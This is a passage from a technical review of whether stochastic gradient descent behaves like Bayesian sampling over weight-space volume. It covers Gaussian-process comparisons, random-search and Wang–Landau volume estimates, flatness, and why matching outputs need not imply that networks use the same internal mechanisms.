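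The heuristic can therefore explain why networks generalize at all more easily than it can predict which good function a network will learn. Tenfold distortions can't turn a learner that gets half the images wrong into one that gets 2% wrong. But the 913 shared functions all lie within five orders of magnitude, so many pairs are within a factor of 100 of each other, and for those pairs the choice of optimizer can determine which function comes first.

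The limits on d were observed for functions common enough to sample, and they aren't guaranteed to hold elsewhere. In the three-weight network, AND has 14% of the low-loss volume, but d is zero for AND when training runs for long enough, which cancels out any advantage from volume. Skalse gives another extreme example, in which every weight starts at exactly zero. SGD then won't behave like Bayesian sampling from the usual initialization distribution, because volume can only have an influence if the starting weights are spread out.

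Functions that are individually rare can also matter as a group. To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones (last row of the first table). SGD still found nearly all the functions with high Bayesian probability, but 75.7% of its runs ended at functions outside the shared set, compared with 0.7% of the Bayesian draws. This fits the heuristic, since the match got worse when the bias got weaker. However, the test isn't clean, because random labels also force the network to memorize exceptions, which changes the path of training as well as the volumes.

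The group's later study of Boolean functions instead varied the bias by changing the scale of the initial weights. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 combinations of starting weights and training sets and found that a Bayesian calculation captured the main behaviour of SGD. That comparison grouped functions by complexity, so it could not show whether the optimizer preferred one function to another of similar complexity. Even in the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were far more than 100 times as probable as average.

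### Doubts about the Gaussian process

The comparison's reliability depends on how closely the stand-in approximates random sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues ran an early check by labelling ten MNIST images with ten million random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 units, and with ten million draws from the matching Gaussian process. The frequencies of the resulting labelings agreed extremely well. But ten images allow only 1,024 labelings, and the check involved no training data.

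The same 2018 paper includes an earlier version of the comparison with SGD, on Boolean functions with seven inputs. Plain SGD often failed to fit the training set of 118 examples, so the researchers used a variant that trained more often on the examples the network was getting wrong. Its results agreed well with a Gaussian process whose weight scale was 10 and much less well with one whose scale was 1. The trained weights had a variance about ten times smaller than the researchers had assumed in their main experiments. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this as a possible sign that SGD favours flat regions even more than their volume would suggest. Some of the agreement could come from choosing the scale that fit best. The 2020 study left less room for this because it took the weight scale from the trained networks' initialization.

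Mingard and colleagues also ran one test without a Gaussian process. They drew 10^10 random weight settings for the seven-input network from the Boolean experiments and kept those that gave the right output on 32 of the 128 inputs. They defined a function by its outputs on all 128 inputs. For every target they tried, SGD's probabilities were similar in size to the sampled ones, although with cross-entropy loss SGD roughly doubled the probability of the most common function. Expectation propagation did badly on the more complex targets, and for the most complex it never produced the same function twice. This supports their suspicion that some of the mismatch in their cross-entropy results comes from the approximation and not from SGD. The test covers only functions with large volumes, because they had to choose targets that random networks produce fairly often.

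In response to *why neural networks generalise*, a contributor to the *Alignment Newsletter* called the Gaussian-process estimate "a fairly delicate affair" and doubted that it applied to real networks. Skalse replied that others had used Gaussian processes successfully for large image classifiers such as ResNet50. The Boolean test is stronger evidence because it samples the weights of the same network that SGD trains. Random search has since made similar tests possible on small image tasks.

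Another commenter objected that the plots showed large departures from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. A strong correlation proves that the architecture contributes a bias, but SGD could also contribute one. After a rough calculation from the figures, the commenter accepted that most of the bias comes from the untrained network, but said the evidence couldn't rule out a small contribution from SGD. Skalse agreed that SGD contributes some bias.

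In Mingard and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the neural tangent kernel matched SGD less closely than random sampling did, although the kernel describes gradient descent itself, in an infinitely wide network with an infinitely small learning rate. The functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's runs, even with ten million samples. The researchers suspected that the tiny learning rate was the cause. In this limit, the hidden layers also keep essentially the same features throughout training, whereas finite networks learn new ones. This is one reason why a match in outputs doesn't show that the internal algorithm is the same.

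### Later theory

The work from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on when SGD should resemble a Bayesian sampler. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. They approximated the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the posterior predicted. Their theory corrects for this with

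p(w|X) ∝ ρ(w) p_s(w)^(mD)

where p_s is the distribution that SGD settles into, ρ is the prior, m is the number of training examples and D measures how easily SGD moves through the region. After the correction, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference that is zero for a perfect match) of 0.003. D depends on a length scale that the researchers chose by checking which values fitted SGD's results, so the agreement is partly the result of tuning.

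Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that their theory explains the 2020 results. It may explain part of them. The theory describes SGD that has run long enough to reach a local steady state, and does not cover Adam or other adaptive optimizers. Most of the 2020 runs, however, stopped at the first perfect fit, and many used Adam.

Gradient descent might not reach the posterior even after a very long run. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that the result can depend on the order of two limits, infinite training time and zero noise. Bayesian sampling lets training run forever with some noise and then reduces the noise to zero. Noiseless gradient descent removes the noise first, and can then stay trapped in one part of weight space indefinitely. The type of noise also matters. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) shows that Langevin dynamics in discrete steps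 differs from SGD only in its noise, which is independent for each weight, whereas SGD's noise comes from the choice of examples.

In the three-weight network, gradient descent never changes x − y, and neither does SGD's random choice of examples. Independent noise on each weight would let x − y drift, and a long enough run could then reach AND.

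## Random search and volume estimates on image classifiers

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process because random weights almost never fit 10,000 images. With a few dozen images, researchers can sample the weights of a real network directly and compare the results with gradient descent. Such experiments began in 2022, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them about whether volume alone explains good generalization. Most of the experiments record only test accuracy, which is a coarser measure than Mingard and colleagues' strings of test labels because many different functions have the same accuracy.

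### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check draws random weights until a setting fits the training data, so the probability of finding each solution is proportional to its low-loss volume. The number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Coin flips would correctly label n two-class examples with probability 2^(−n), which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. For 600 examples in ten classes, random guesses would all be correct with probability 10^(−600).

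In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) applied guess-and-check to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. LeNet can fit these training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, yet the networks found by guess-and-check were about as accurate on test images as those trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimizer, and proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

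They compared the two methods only among networks with similar training loss. In the slides for *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this grouping, because most of the networks found by guess-and-check have a higher loss. For larger training sets, they used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time, and again got accuracy similar to SGD's. They note that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves the network step by step doesn't sample in proportion to volume.

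### Initialization and loss normalization

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent match to the starting weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies every output score by the same constant and leaves the classifications unchanged. Guess-and-check therefore gives the same results at any weight scale, while SGD's results depend on the scale. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for LeNet and produce large scores. Under the logistic loss, the slope with respect to the score is 0.27 when the correct class leads by 1 and about 2 × 10^(−9) when it leads by 20. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, the slope is almost zero and SGD effectively stops.

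Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to the layer's size, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3% while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore moves towards networks that generalize better, even among those that already fit the training images. In Scherlis and Belrose's decomposition, this effect is part of the density ratio.

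Their other objection is to how Chiang and colleagues compared losses. Scaling up the weights of a network that makes no errors lowers its loss without changing any classification, so a fair comparison has to remove the effect of scale. Chiang and colleagues did this by dividing each score by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). This norm can grow with a layer's width even when the layer doesn't amplify its input any more. For example, a layer that copies k inputs unchanged has norm √k.

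Peleg and Hein instead divided the score by its steepest slope with respect to the input image, across the training and test images. This gives a rough measure of how far an image lies from the boundary between the classes. At a fixed loss, guess-and-check improved as networks got wider under Chiang and colleagues' normalization, but got worse under this one. Because the conclusion depends on the normalization, Peleg and Hein based their main results on average test accuracy, without grouping networks by loss.

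By that measure, wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but little or no better when found by guess-and-check. The chance that random weights fit the training data also stayed the same as width increased. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check, and SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed level, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. These patterns held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. But the training sets had at most 32 images, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

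### Entropy and training loss

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) defined the entropy of a set of networks as the logarithm of its volume. He estimated it on a small spiral dataset with a Monte Carlo method, which avoided having to draw random weights until some fit the data. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

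Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to several tasks. They compared the most common, or high-entropy, networks with SGD-trained networks at equal training loss, and the high-entropy networks generally did better. According to the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, this advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one example it disappears once the network is wide enough, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width improves SGD more than it improves random search.

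Sampled and trained networks can differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) uses modular arithmetic to compare high-entropy networks with networks trained by AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay. Both generalized, but after they memorized new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. The high-entropy networks' weights also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a layer uses.

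### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because Peleg and Hein used so few training images. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Their networks had binary weights (−1 or 1), so a network with N weights had 2^N possible settings. Their base model had 75,958 weights.

Let g(A, Q) be the number of parameter settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. When A is at its maximum, the Q with the largest g gives the test accuracy that guess-and-check would produce most often. The Wang–Landau method, from statistical physics, estimates g with a random walk.

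1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set the number of visits to each pair to zero, and set a factor f to e, about 2.72.
2. Flip a few weights at random (usually three to nine in these experiments) and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). If the new pair appears ten times as common as the current one, for example, accept one time in ten.
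4. Multiply g for the pair where the walk now stands by f, and add one to its visits.
5. Once the visits are nearly even across pairs, replace f with its square root, reset the visits and continue. Stop when the logarithm of f is no more than 2^(−17).

An unweighted random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common kinds of network. Step 3 counteracts this by making the walk less likely to enter pairs with a high estimated g. If one pair contains a thousand times as many networks as another, the walk visits both equally often only when their estimated g values differ by the same factor. Equally frequent visits are therefore a sign that the estimated ratios are right. A large f changes the estimates quickly at first, and smaller values refine them later.

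To make the calculation feasible, the Pakman and colleagues experiments covered only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies around the peak. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of that range and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures with BinaryConnect, a form of gradient descent that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight and uses its sign in the network. These are the test accuracies for the base model on MNIST:

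| Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | Mini-batch SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The lead of full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training image at each step, fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. The trend is less clear in relative terms. The typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Against mini-batch SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The gap also didn't shrink steadily in every architecture. In a deeper model on MNIST, full-batch gradient descent led by 25.7 points, then 8.3, then 12.6.

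With more data, the networks that fit the training set also became more alike in test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase. Their results support a narrowing gap over this range but don't show that it closes. The results are also for binary weights and may not fully apply to ordinary networks.

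Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical networks, perhaps only partly because they used more data than Peleg and Hein. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, so network size may matter too. Pakman and colleagues' binary weights could also explain some of the difference.

### When random search must generalize

A short calculation shows why volume can be enough for good generalization. Suppose the labels come from a function f that random weights compute with probability P(f). A network with an error rate above ε fits n independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, then, such bad networks that still fit the data take up less than e^(−εn) of weight space, while the networks that compute f always fit and take up P(f). The chance that guess-and-check returns a bad network is therefore at most

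e^(−εn) / P(f)

This is small once n is well above log(1/P(f))/ε. The bound depends on the network only through P(f), so the number of weights has no direct effect on it.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-Uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) showed that P(f) can be large enough when a much smaller network computes f. Suppose a network has ten inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, and each of its 1,100 weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If three hidden units are enough to compute f, the network computes f whenever those units' 33 weights have the right values and the outgoing weights of the other 97 units are zero. The remaining 970 weights can take any value, so P(f) is at least 3^(−130). By the bound above, about 2,950 examples then guarantee an error rate below 5% with 99% probability. If all 1,100 weights had to take particular values, the same guarantee would need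 about 24,300 examples.

The argument works only for weights from a discrete set, because a continuous weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights by letting every weight vary within a small range that barely changes the output. If a network of width w and depth d computes the target, a random network of width W and depth D that fits the training data has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds when an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

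These bounds guarantee that random search generalizes, but gradient descent may still do better. Alexander and colleagues proved that it does in one setting, matrix factorization, where a network's weight matrices combine to approximate a target matrix. They also showed that guess-and-check generalizes worse as these networks get wider and better as they get deeper. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang's bound, which also becomes weaker as W grows.

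The effects of width and depth on random fitting networks differ from study to study:

| Study | Setting | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two-class images, at most 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Zhang | Small spiral dataset | Not compared | Better |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten-class images, binary weights | Better in five of six comparisons | Better in three of six |
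| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |

These results leave no general rule for predicting how a wider or deeper architecture will change the typical solution.

### Volume around a single trained network

For larger networks, researchers usually start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. Flat solutions tolerate larger changes than sharp ones. Small differences in flatness multiply across dimensions, so a region 1% wider than another in each of 4,810 directions has about 6 × 10^20 times the volume.

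Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, objected that earlier research on flatness had compared good solutions only with each other. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared them with bad ones. They first trained an image classifier with 13 optimizers, two of which used no gradients, and every version generalized far better than a linear model. To obtain bad solutions, they "poisoned" the training set with extra, wrongly labeled examples, which produced networks that fitted the original data but generalized poorly. The low-loss regions around these networks were much smaller than those around normally trained ones, both on a spiral dataset and on photographs of house numbers.

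Huang and colleagues estimated volume by moving from the trained weights in a random direction until the loss crossed a threshold. If r is the distance moved and n is the number of weights, the volume is the average of r^n over all directions, multiplied by the volume of a ball of radius 1. The method misses any part of the low-loss region that a straight line from the trained weights can't reach without leaving the region.

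Scherlis and Belrose identified a more serious source of underestimation. Suppose the distance in a network with 1,000 weights is 1 in almost every direction but 1.1 in one direction out of a million. Since 1.1^1000 is about 2.5 × 10^41, the rare directions contribute nearly all the volume, yet a sample of 100 directions will almost certainly miss them. The estimator is correct when averaged over many repetitions, but a single run is usually far too low. They put the typical shortfall in real networks at millions of orders of magnitude. The chance of overshooting by m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m), so one can treat the result as a lower bound.

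Scherlis and Belrose's improved estimator samples flat directions more often and then corrects for this. It can find those directions using the running average of squared gradients that Adam already stores for each weight. They also weighted the volume by the initialization distribution, which keeps it finite. They set a limit on the KL divergence instead of the loss. The KL divergence measures how far the network's output probabilities have moved from those of the original.

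For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that a random draw from the initialization distribution would land in this neighbourhood with probability

1 / 10^(360,000,000)

This estimate covers only the neighbourhood of one trained model, so it is not an estimate of P(f). The estimator also tends to underestimate volume, so even the neighbourhood may be much larger than estimated. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

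They also poisoned ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, by adding a term to its loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. At the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller neighbourhood than the normal one, whether or not the estimator favoured flat directions. But its neighbourhood was larger for much of training, until about 30,000 steps, around when the losses on the validation images and the separate set diverged sharply.

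Poisoning changes both how much a network has to fit and how well it generalizes. Fan and colleagues found that low-loss regions also shrink when the extra training examples have correct labels. Some of the shrinkage in Huang and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the extra examples themselves, although wrong labels reduced volume more than the same number of correct ones.

### Flatness depends on the parameterization

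Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, objected that one can make a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing what it computes. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU unit and two weights outputs v · ReLU(ux), which is the same function when u = 1 and v = 1 as when u = 100 and v = 0.01. For x = 1, increasing v by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01 at the first setting and by 1 at the second. The second network is therefore a hundred times more sensitive to v, though it generalizes equally well.

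Volume partly avoids this problem. At the second setting, the low-loss region is a hundred times longer in the direction of u and a hundred times narrower in the direction of v, so its area is the same. These changes don't cancel when the layers have different numbers of weights. If one layer has n₁ weights and the next has n₂, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second's by α multiplies the region's raw volume by α^(n₁ − n₂). For layers of 75,264 and 640 weights, as in Pakman and colleagues' base model but with real-valued weights, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's would enlarge the volume by a factor of 2^74,624.

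The objection therefore applies to any comparison based on the raw volume around individual networks. Fan and colleagues reduced the effect by perturbing each part of the network in proportion to the size of its weights. Two equivalent networks can have different local volumes even when volume is weighted by the initialization distribution. For a fixed initialization distribution, P(f) avoids this problem because it adds up all the equivalent parameter settings.

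### Sharp solutions that generalize

Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A fully connected network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images reached 97.7% test accuracy, and the same architecture trained on 60 images reached 67.5%. Both kinds of network fit the 60 images, so both solve the smaller task. Using the loss on those 60 images alone, Fan and colleagues found much more volume around the less accurate networks.

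This is evidence for the volume hypothesis, because gradient descent on 60 images finds the larger solutions and never the ones that generalize better. But it contradicts the idea that the flattest solutions generalize best. With more data, the largest solutions stop fitting or shrink fastest, and a previously small solution becomes the largest. For the MNIST network, the greatest distance the weights could move fell by about a third when the amount of data increased tenfold. Flatness can still be a useful guide when the data stay the same. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that searches for flat regions, found larger and slightly more accurate solutions in these experiments.

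The pattern did not hold on a spiral dataset or on modular arithmetic with larger training sets, where gradient descent sometimes found solutions with less volume around them than the alternatives Fan and colleagues measured. Those solutions could still have more total volume if there are enough of them, but the method doesn't count them.

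## Why matching outputs do not show matching mechanisms

The comparisons so far have been between outputs. Mingard and colleagues counted strings of test labels, and most of the random-search studies recorded only accuracy. Many different weight settings compute each function, and the counts don't show which of them training reached. SGD and Bayesian sampling could therefore find the same functions equally often but differ in how often they find each algorithm.

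### A function's volume is a sum

Suppose one could sort all the weight settings that compute a function f by their mechanism m. The prior probability of f would then be

P(f) = Σ_m P(f, m)

where P(f, m) is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute f by mechanism m. After conditioning on a training set S, the probabilities for Bayesian sampling and for SGD have the same form:

P_B(f|S) = Σ_m P_B(f, m|S)

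P_SGD(f|S) = Σ_m P_SGD(f, m|S)

Experiments on outputs compare the two totals, and two totals can be equal when none of their terms are. A conclusion about algorithms needs the further assumption that

P_SGD(m|f, S) = P_B(m|f, S)

In words, among the training runs that learn f, each mechanism must appear as often as its share of f's volume predicts.

Suppose a function has a posterior probability of 20%, and mechanism A takes up 90% of its volume while mechanism B takes up 10%. Suppose also that when the optimizer learns this function, it finds A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time.

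| Outcome | Bayesian sampling | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| f, computed by A | 18% | 2% |
| f, computed by B | 2% | 18% |
| f in total | 20% | 20% |

On a plot of functions, f would lie exactly on the line of perfect agreement. But using volume to predict the algorithm would give the wrong answer in nine out of ten of the runs that learned f. Real trained networks can also compute the same function by different mechanisms, such as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition.

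A plot with one point per mechanism might not show the reversal either. SGD under-represents A by a factor of nine and over-represents B by the same factor, so both would fall within the tenfold agreement that Mingard and colleagues typically found between functions on MNIST. A gap of that size looks small on a logarithmic scale, but here it determines which algorithm the network learns.

The example assumes that A and B have fairly similar volumes. If A had a million times the volume of B, ninefold distortions could not reverse their order. The volumes of mechanisms may well differ by that much, but we cannot tell whether they do from a match between functions.

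### The Gaussian process has no learned circuit

The Bayesian sample in the main comparison cannot fill this gap, because it contained no networks to inspect. Each draw from the Gaussian process was a list of outputs on the test images, without any weights.

The training labels don't change a Gaussian process's covariance formula. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes such a model as working in a feature space fixed in advance, where the features are the quantities that the hidden units compute from the input. The labels affect only how the model combines these features.

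A network can fit data this way because it has so many units. Suppose the output is the sum of N units' contributions divided by √N. If training shifts each unit's outgoing weight by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, the N shifts change the output by about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. With a million units, each weight moves by only about 0.001. As N goes to infinity, the output still changes but the individual units do not, so training builds no circuit to compare with SGD's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likens this limit to "lazy" training, in which gradient descent barely moves the weights.

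### Feature learning at finite width

Finite Bayesian networks do learn features. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer, where the width and the number of training examples are both large and the ratio of examples to width, α, is fixed. As α approaches zero, the network becomes infinitely wide relative to its data.

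Corti and colleagues first measured feature learning as the squared distance between the average hidden-layer activity for two classes. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, they calculated how this distance varies with the posterior's temperature, which sets how much training error the posterior tolerates. The distance peaked at an intermediate temperature. The peak nearly disappeared with random labels, and it disappeared entirely in the infinite-width limit, where training doesn't change the distance. They also found that a unit's incoming weights, which are independent under the prior, are correlated under the posterior.

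The network's average prediction changed much less. It kept its infinite-width form, except that the covariance formula was multiplied by a single number that depends on the data. In these networks, feature learning is visible in the hidden layer but not in the form of the average prediction. The review *Lecture notes* (2026) cites a similar result for deep linear networks, in which feature learning affects the generalization error only at second order or higher.

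This is good evidence that outputs can be a poor guide to a network's internals, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because two networks could separate the classes by different amounts and still use the same mechanism. Corti and colleagues also didn't compare their posterior with SGD.

Their analysis does cast doubt on whether the Gaussian process describes what happened inside the networks in the 2020 experiments. The infinite-width description applies only when a network has many more hidden units than training examples, but Mingard and colleagues' main network had about ten training images for every unit in a hidden layer. It could have learned features that its Gaussian process lacked, even though their outputs agreed.

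Other recent theory also goes beyond the limit. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* studies two-layer networks with about as many examples as weights, where substantial feature learning is possible. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) uses the mathematics of rare events to predict how finite networks deviate from the Gaussian process. Neither paper counts how often each of several algorithms appears.

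### Sampling the weights of a real network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples the weights of a finite network without using a Gaussian process. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower points have higher posterior probability. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps using the landscape's slope computed from the whole training set, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the samples follow the posterior.

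Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC to a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They collected 720 samples from three separate chains, using more computation than 60 million passes of SGD through the data. They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on a version with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Agreement is the share of images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's.

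| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, averaged over samples | 89.6% | 94.0% (between chains) | 70.9% | 86.0% (between chains) |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| 50 SGD networks, averaged | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |

The HMC figures average the predictions of many networks, so the last row is the fairer comparison. On ordinary images, the two averages have nearly the same accuracy, and SGD agrees with HMC almost as often as the HMC chains agree with each other. Most of the difference appears only on corrupted images, where HMC is six points less accurate and the gap between those two agreement rates grows from 2.5 points to 6.7.

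For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a single chain covered nearly the same range as all the chains together. But some individual weights followed clearly different distributions in different chains. These differences don't prove that the chains found different mechanisms, since reordering a network's units changes its weights without changing what it computes.

### Weights that the training data never test

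*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same group, explains HMC's poor results on corrupted images. It starts with the corner pixels of MNIST, which are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the fit. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and each posterior sample gives them random values. Ordinary training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, shrinks these weights to zero.

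The two kinds of network can behave identically as long as the corner pixels stay at 0. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 weights on corner pixels, drawn independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. If all 100 pixels change from 0 to 1, the unit's input shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1, whereas it would not shift if the weights were zero.

Izmailov and colleagues show that the problem extends to any linear dependency among the inputs, meaning a weighted sum of inputs that stays constant across the training data. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate and an SGD-trained network was 69% accurate, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images. To test this explanation, they changed the prior so that weights in the unused directions had little variance, and the Bayesian networks became more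 robust.

Weight decay matters more than gradient descent in this example. The slope of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel, so the slope is zero if the pixel is always black. Without weight decay, gradient descent would leave the weight at its random starting value, just as Bayesian sampling from the initialization distribution would. The example also doesn't establish that the networks use different algorithms, since both might recognize the digit itself in the same way. But it shows that matching outputs on familiar inputs can hide a systematic difference in the weights.

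### When a function determines its weights

A serious objection to this argument is that a function may determine the weights that produce it. If only one setting of the weights could produce a function, the sum over mechanisms would have only one term, and matching functions would imply matching mechanisms. This is true for some ReLU networks, apart from two harmless changes. One can reorder the units within a layer, or rescale the weights before and after a unit so that the changes cancel, as in the earlier example of a sharp network.

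The simplest case is a single unit with output v · ReLU(wx + b). Suppose the output is 0 up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. The kink gives −b/w = 1 and the slope gives vw = 2. These equations determine v, w and b except for a choice of scale.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this idea to deeper networks. With several inputs, each unit switches on or off along a boundary that appears as a crease in the network's output. Boundaries for the first layer are straight and give its weights up to scale. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, and if the two units are in adjacent layers, the size of the bend gives the weight between them. Their algorithm accurately recovered the first layer of small trained and untrained networks, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

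Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* that every architecture whose layers never get wider has at least some networks for which, apart from degenerate cases, any network of the same shape that computes the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended this guarantee in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer.

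These theorems guarantee that such weights exist and even fill a region of weight space, but not that training finds them. For example, if two units in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them can change without affecting the output. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how often random networks are free of such extra redundancies. Their experiments suggest that the chance falls towards zero with depth and rises towards one as the width and input dimension increase. Grillo and Montúfar found redundancies even in networks where removing any unit would change the output.

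A small test set also provides far too little information. Phuong and Lampert's theorem assumes that the two networks give the same real-valued output at every point in a continuous region of inputs. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) notes that its conditions rule out a finite sample for the same reason. Results for finite samples, such as those in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), can rule out other solutions close to a given weight setting, but not distant ones. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm uses finitely many inputs, but it chooses them to locate the creases and needs at least roughly as many inputs as there are weights.

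Mingard and colleagues' main network had about 1.85 million weights, and they identified its function by 100 binary labels. No finite list of labels can determine the weights, even if the 10,000 training labels are added, because a small enough change to all the weights leaves every label the same unless a score is exactly zero.

On tasks with discrete inputs, even the complete function is a finite list. The earlier example of OR shows what is missing. A lookup table can compute the score

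ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a + b − 1) − 1/4

while an adding unit can compute ReLU(a + b) − 1/2. Both scores have the right sign on all four inputs. At a = b = 1/2, however, the lookup table's score is −1/4 and the adding unit's is 1/2, so they give different answers. That input distinguishes the two mechanisms, but it isn't part of the task, and a test set drawn from the task would never include it.

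### The data a mechanism-level test needs

A direct test would begin with a rule for deciding which mechanism a network uses. The rule could rely on internal activity, the effects of disabling units, or responses to inputs outside the task, but it must be the same for trained and sampled networks. It also needs a category for networks that mix mechanisms or use an unknown one, because classifying these as A or B would distort the measured share of each.

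The trained sample is the easier of the two to obtain. Researchers would train one architecture many times from a stated initialization distribution and save the final weights as well as the outputs. With a hundred runs that learned f, an estimated share of 90% would have a standard error of three percentage points, easily small enough to tell 90% from 10%.

To measure the volumes, researchers would need to sample weights from the posterior of the same finite network, with the same prior and error tolerance. Random search can do this for very small networks, and HMC can for somewhat larger ones if its chains move between mechanisms often enough to measure each one's share of the volume. A chain that stays in A's region would overestimate A's volume, even if it predicts the test labels well. If B holds only a millionth of the volume, ordinary sampling will almost never find it, so researchers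 would have to estimate its volume separately.

The comparison should then use only networks that compute the same function with similar loss. Repeating the training at several learning rates would be another check, since volume alone can't explain why the shares of A and B would change with the learning rate.

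## Bayesian predictions in two small models: superposition and in-context regression

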